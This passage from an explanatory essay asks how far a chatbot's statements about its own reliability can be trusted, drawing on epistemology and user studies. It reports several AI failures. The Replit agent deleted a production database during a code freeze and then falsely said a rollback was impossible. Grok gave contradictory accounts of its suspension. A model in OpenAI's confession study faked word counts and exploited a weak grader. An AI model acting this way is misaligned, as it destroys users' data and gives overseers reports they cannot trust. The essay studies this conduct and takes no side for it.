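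$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.98}{0.7 \times 0.98 + 0.3 \times 0.95} \approx 0.706$$

The user started at 70% and is now at 70.6%.

Now suppose the user skips the question and asks for 20 approval dates that they have already looked up. If 90% of reliable chatbots pass this test and 20% of unreliable ones do, a pass raises the estimate much further:

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.913$$

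Passing the test is stronger evidence that a chatbot is reliable than a "yes" when it is asked whether it is trustworthy. A reliable chatbot is 4.5 times as likely as an unreliable one to pass, but only 1.03 times as likely to say "yes". It would take about 48 independent "yes" answers to provide as much evidence as one pass, and asking the same chatbot 48 times doesn't produce independent answers.

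A "no" would be more useful. With the same numbers, it would lower the estimate from 70% to 48%, but the user would hear it only about 3% of the time. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* similarly advises that when a chatbot admits to low confidence in a single answer, that is a good sign that the answer can't be trusted.

### "I may make mistakes"

Few chatbots answer with a plain "yes". Most add that they can make mistakes, which is true and sounds modest. But post-training teaches chatbots to say this, and if reliable and unreliable ones both say it in every reply, the estimate stays at 70%.

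A warning can be informative if the chatbot uses it selectively. If a chatbot gets 80% of dates right and adds a warning to 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, answers with a warning are right half the time, and answers without one are right 86% of the time. If the developer made the chatbot add the same warning to every answer, users would lose this information.

A chatbot's apology is no better as evidence. The AI Weirdness post "ChatGPT will apologize for anything" describes telling ChatGPT that it had advised a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised, although that conversation never took place. A chatbot can also apologise for an answer that was right, such as a correct date.

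### Using a source to certify itself

Someone who takes a chatbot's word for its own reliability is reasoning like this:

1. The chatbot says that it is reliable about drug approval dates.
2. What the chatbot says about itself is probably true.
3. So the chatbot is probably reliable about drug approval dates.

A user who believes a chatbot's claim to be trustworthy relies on two premises, that the chatbot made the claim and that what it says is true. The user can confirm the first by reading the reply. The user's only grounds for the second are a general confidence in the chatbot, and the question was whether that confidence is justified.

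Circular reasoning is harder to see when it is spread over many small steps. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver called Roxanne who trusts her fuel gauge without knowing whether it works. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and then that the gauge is right this time because its reading matches the tank. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. It must be a mistake, because she would reach the same conclusion about a gauge stuck on "full".

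A user can easily do the same with a chatbot. They might ask for 50 approval dates, ask "Is that right?" after each one, get "yes" every time, and conclude that the chatbot scored 50 out of 50.

Stewart Cohen called the underlying difficulty the problem of easy knowledge. If people can learn things from a source without first knowing that it is reliable, then Roxanne's steps seem to be allowed and she reaches her conclusion far too easily. If they must first know that it is reliable, it is hard to see how anyone could come to trust their own eyes, because every test of eyesight requires looking at something.

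Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examined this second problem using an argument from a track record. Someone believes, on the basis of sight, that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and there is one. They form many more beliefs in the same way, find that 97% of them are true, and conclude that sense perception is reliable. The conclusion isn't among the premises, so the argument isn't circular in the ordinary sense. But somebody had to look out of the window to establish that the goldfinch was there, which already relied on sight. Checking a photograph instead would rely on sight too.

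Alston thought that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. The person making it must be justified in believing its premises, and Alston argued that seeing a goldfinch is enough to justify believing that it is there, as long as there is no reason for doubt. The person doesn't have to show first that sight is reliable. If they did, they would also have to show that whatever they used to show this was reliable, and so on without end.

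However, he accepted that the argument can't rationally persuade anyone who truly doubts their senses, since that person would reject the premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that the problem has no completely satisfactory solution.

Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is trustworthy already has doubts, so even on Alston's lenient view the chatbot's own word can't rationally remove them. The problem Alston raised arises only for what he called basic sources, whose reliability nobody can support without using the source itself. A chatbot isn't a basic source, because anyone can check its answers without using it, for example by looking up Leqembi's approval date in the FDA's records.

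### When a self-report has been checked

A chatbot's reports about itself can become good evidence once someone has checked them against the facts. Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 of a chatbot's drug dates against official records and finds that its stated confidence was well calibrated. When the chatbot next gives a drug date with 90% confidence, the user has a reason to believe that figure. This reasoning is not circular, because the evidence for the chatbot's calibration comes from the official records.

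People treat instruments the same way. If a thermometer has agreed with a better one at many temperatures, they trust it somewhat when they use it alone.

Checking a chatbot's reliability justifies trusting it only under the conditions that were checked. A new version of the model may behave differently, and so may the same version when the subject or the wording of the request changes. Alston defined a source's reliability as its tendency to produce true beliefs in the situations in which it normally functions. By that standard, a test on famous American drugs is weak evidence of the reliability of a chatbot that people use to look up obscure drugs in small countries.

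### The Replit agent and the lost database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building software with an AI agent from the programming platform Replit. During a code freeze, when the agent was not supposed to change anything, it deleted his production database, the live data his application used. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him a rollback to an earlier state would not work.

Lemkin got his data back. In a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he wrote that the agent had said it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but "the rollback did work". Fortune reported instead that he recovered the data manually, but by both accounts the agent was wrong.

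The agent had admitted to the deletion and called it a catastrophic failure. This was correct, and it may have made the agent's next claim more believable. But an agent can report an action accurately from the commands in its input and still be wrong about a feature of the platform. According to Fortune, Lemkin thought that the agent had either made up the answer or not known about the recovery options, two explanations that an outside observer can't tell apart.

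The case is also a warning against relying on a chatbot's "no". The agent understated what was possible, and a user who believed it might have given up the data, even though an admission of weakness is often more informative than a boast. Lemkin had better evidence available. He could try the rollback feature himself or consult what appears to be Replit's description of it, quoted in The Stack, as covering "any database changes".

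### Grok's explanations of its suspension

On 11 August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. When the account returned, users asked Grok what had happened. Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory answers.

In one, which AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) describes, Grok said the suspension followed its statements accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. It also accused Musk of censoring it. In another, which NDTV quotes, it said that it "was never suspended" and that the screenshot of the suspension was fake. Musk called the suspension a "dumb error" and said that even Grok didn't know the reason, according to Amin (2025), in *Why Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Was Suspended On X?*

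In The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025), Grok reasonably began by saying that the reason for the suspension was unclear because neither X nor xAI had made an official statement. It then added that "Grok itself" had blamed the suspension on its comments about Gaza, in posts that no longer existed, and that X had flagged those comments as hateful conduct. The chatbot was using its own earlier guess as a source, so a reader who saw both replies might have thought that two separate sources agreed.

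The suspension happened after Grok's training, so its weights are very unlikely to contain the reason. Grok could have learned it only from its input, such as a post it fetched. Outsiders can tell that the denial was wrong, but without an official explanation they can't tell whether any of the reasons Grok gave was right.

### Better and worse questions

Some questions about reliability leave a chatbot much less room for an empty answer than others. The table starts with the least informative.

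| Question | What the model can draw on | How a user could check the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Are you trustworthy? | General descriptions of chatbots | No clear way |
| Are you good at drug approval dates? | A rough idea of which subjects are hard | Test it on many dates |
| How sure are you that it was 6 July 2023? | An internal signal about this answer | Look up the date |
| Does this press release give that date? | The release, in the model's input | Read the release |

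Nearly every chatbot can answer "yes" when asked whether it is trustworthy, because hardly anything could prove that answer wrong. A chatbot's general statements about itself can also differ from its behaviour. For example, models said they found one of two kinds of source more credible but followed the other.

Asking a chatbot whether it can do a particular task is more specific than asking whether it is trustworthy, but models' forecasts of their success at programming tasks were mostly far too high. A chatbot's confidence in a single answer can be much more informative, as Claude Sonnet 5's was on trivia questions.

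The question about the press release is the most promising because the model can read the evidence. Suppose that 85% of the citations a chatbot gives support its statements. When the user pastes in the cited page and asks, the chatbot says "supported" for 95% of the supported statements and 15% of the unsupported ones. An answer of "supported" then raises the chance that the page supports the statement from 85% to 97%, and "not supported" lowers it to 25%. These rates are invented, and a real model might do worse with a long page or an exception in a footnote. The user can ask the chatbot to quote the sentence that gives the date, then search the page for that sentence.

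The answer is narrower, though, because a page can support a statement that is false or out of date.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make one kind of self-report more accurate. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession records the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any doubts or difficult judgements.

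A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. Ordinary training rewards an answer for many things at once, so a model can gain by hiding a shortcut. Because the confession is rewarded separately, the model loses nothing by admitting the shortcut there. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained from the bad behaviour.

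In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model added "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as though it had counted the words. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The share of violations it failed to confess therefore depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of the cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

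Even so, a model's report that it broke no instruction could be far more informative than a "yes" to a general question. Suppose the model breaks an instruction in 30% of all cases, does so without confessing in 4.4% of all cases, and never confesses falsely. When it reports no violation, the chance that it committed one falls from 30% to about 6%. That chance would be slightly higher if some confessions were false, because fewer of the reports of no violation would then come from compliant answers.

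The researchers also rewarded the model using a weak grader that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, which got worse, while its confessions became more accurate. By the end it confessed to nearly all of its violations. The researchers suggest that a true account with evidence is usually easier to write than a false one that convinces the grader. This assumption might not hold for a more capable model that is better at inventing a convincing story.

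Most of the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This limits the method's use for factual questions. A model could confess that it cited the FDA's press release without opening it, but not that it gave the wrong month for Leqembi's approval if that was the month it had learned.

OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used little computation and data for it. The 4.4% figure also applies only to a model trained this way. An ordinary chatbot told to "confess your mistakes" may have learned to please people, and pressing it harder may produce more admissions without making them more accurate.

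### How people read a chatbot's confidence

Even a well-calibrated chatbot helps only if people can tell when it is unsure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and the questions came from MMLU and a trivia collection.

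The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did worse, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, and on the MMLU questions they mostly overestimated the answers' accuracy. The explanations evidently didn't convey the uncertainty in the token probabilities.

Longer explanations made people trust answers more but did not make them better at telling which were right. A second experiment compared explanations that gave full reasons, short explanations, and single sentences such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words. People's AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence.

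Wording also had a strong effect, which could be useful. People lowered their estimates when an explanation said "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's token probability, and people judged the answers more accurately in those trials. This was a simulation from existing data, since nobody had used a chatbot that adjusted its wording in this way.

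Better judgements of the model also didn't lead to better answers. Participants answered the MMLU questions after reading the model's answers, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Most had no expertise in the subjects and were not supposed to look anything up, so recognising a doubtful answer was less useful to them than it would be to someone who could check it.

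People may assume that a machine is confident before it has said anything. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) had participants watch a person or a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. Both followed the same rules and had the same accuracy and response times. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46.

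They also thought that faster choices were more confident. This is reasonable with people, who tend to hesitate when they are unsure, but a chatbot's speed can depend on how busy the company's servers are.

The difference between machines and people also appeared when the task was comparing the populations of two countries, but not when it was naming the emotion on a face. To find the cause, Colombatto and Fleming first showed people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then made both equally accurate. People still rated the previously better one as more confident, so their existing beliefs about its ability had shaped how confident it seemed. None of these machines explained its choices in words, so the effect could be larger or smaller with a chatbot.

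A slow reply can also impress people. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* describes a test in which 240 participants rated a chatbot as more thoughtful and useful when it took 9 or 20 seconds to answer than when it took 2, even though the content was identical. The two results are compatible, because an answer can seem sure without seeming thoughtful.

### Warnings and verification buttons

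A friendly manner can make people believe false information. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested this on 477 people, who thought they were trying out a new health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt, and it replied with misinformation in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). People who got the more conversational replies found the information more credible.

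Liao and Sundar explain this by what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. Conversation seems to make people drop this assumption and lose some useful suspicion as a result.

The assistant also came with a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button that people had to click to check the information, an optional version of that button, or none of these. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fits the expectation that a constant warning does little because it appears with right and wrong answers alike. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, as nearly half did when it was optional.

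Some of those who chose to click may already have been more sceptical. The compulsory button helps rule this out, because everyone in that group had to use it. A larger limitation is that all the information was false, so the experiment can't show whether the button helps people tell good answers from bad ones or would also make them suspicious of correct ones.

### Checks that don't depend on the chatbot's word

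The most direct way to check a single date is to open the cited page. The user can see in a minute whether the FDA's release names Leqembi, gives the date as 6 July 2023 and refers to traditional approval. The page can still be wrong, like the psychiatry news article with its January date, or it can be right about something slightly different. A good link is also weak evidence of whether the chatbot's other answers are correct.

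Asking a question again in a new chat takes no expertise and can expose random errors. But models often repeat their mistakes, so matching answers don't rule out an error the model has learned well, such as a wrong date.

A second source can catch those errors if it is independent of the first. If two websites each get 10% of dates wrong independently, both will be wrong about the same date only 1% of the time, but that rises to 10% if the second copied the first. Many web pages copy each other without saying so, and a second chatbot may have learned from the same pages or fetched them. For an approval date, the best second source is the agency that made the decision.

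Of these checks, only published error rates describe the chatbot in general, so they come closest to answering "Can I trust you?" They are useful when the test used the same product on the same kind of question. An error rate for short trivia questions answered without web search is a poor guide to how often the chatbot gets drug dates wrong when it can search, and developers may have changed the model since the test. Even an accurate rate doesn't show which answers are wrong.

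An organisation that needs thousands of dates can measure its own rate. Suppose a pharmacy looks up a random sample of 100 dates that a chatbot has given it and finds no mistakes. A chatbot with an error rate of 3% would produce such a clean sample only about 5% of the time, since

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$$

so the true rate is probably below 3%. If the pharmacy also records the chatbot's stated confidence, any mistakes in a larger sample will show whether low confidence picks them out. It will have to repeat the check when the developer releases a new version, or when it starts asking about drugs from another country.
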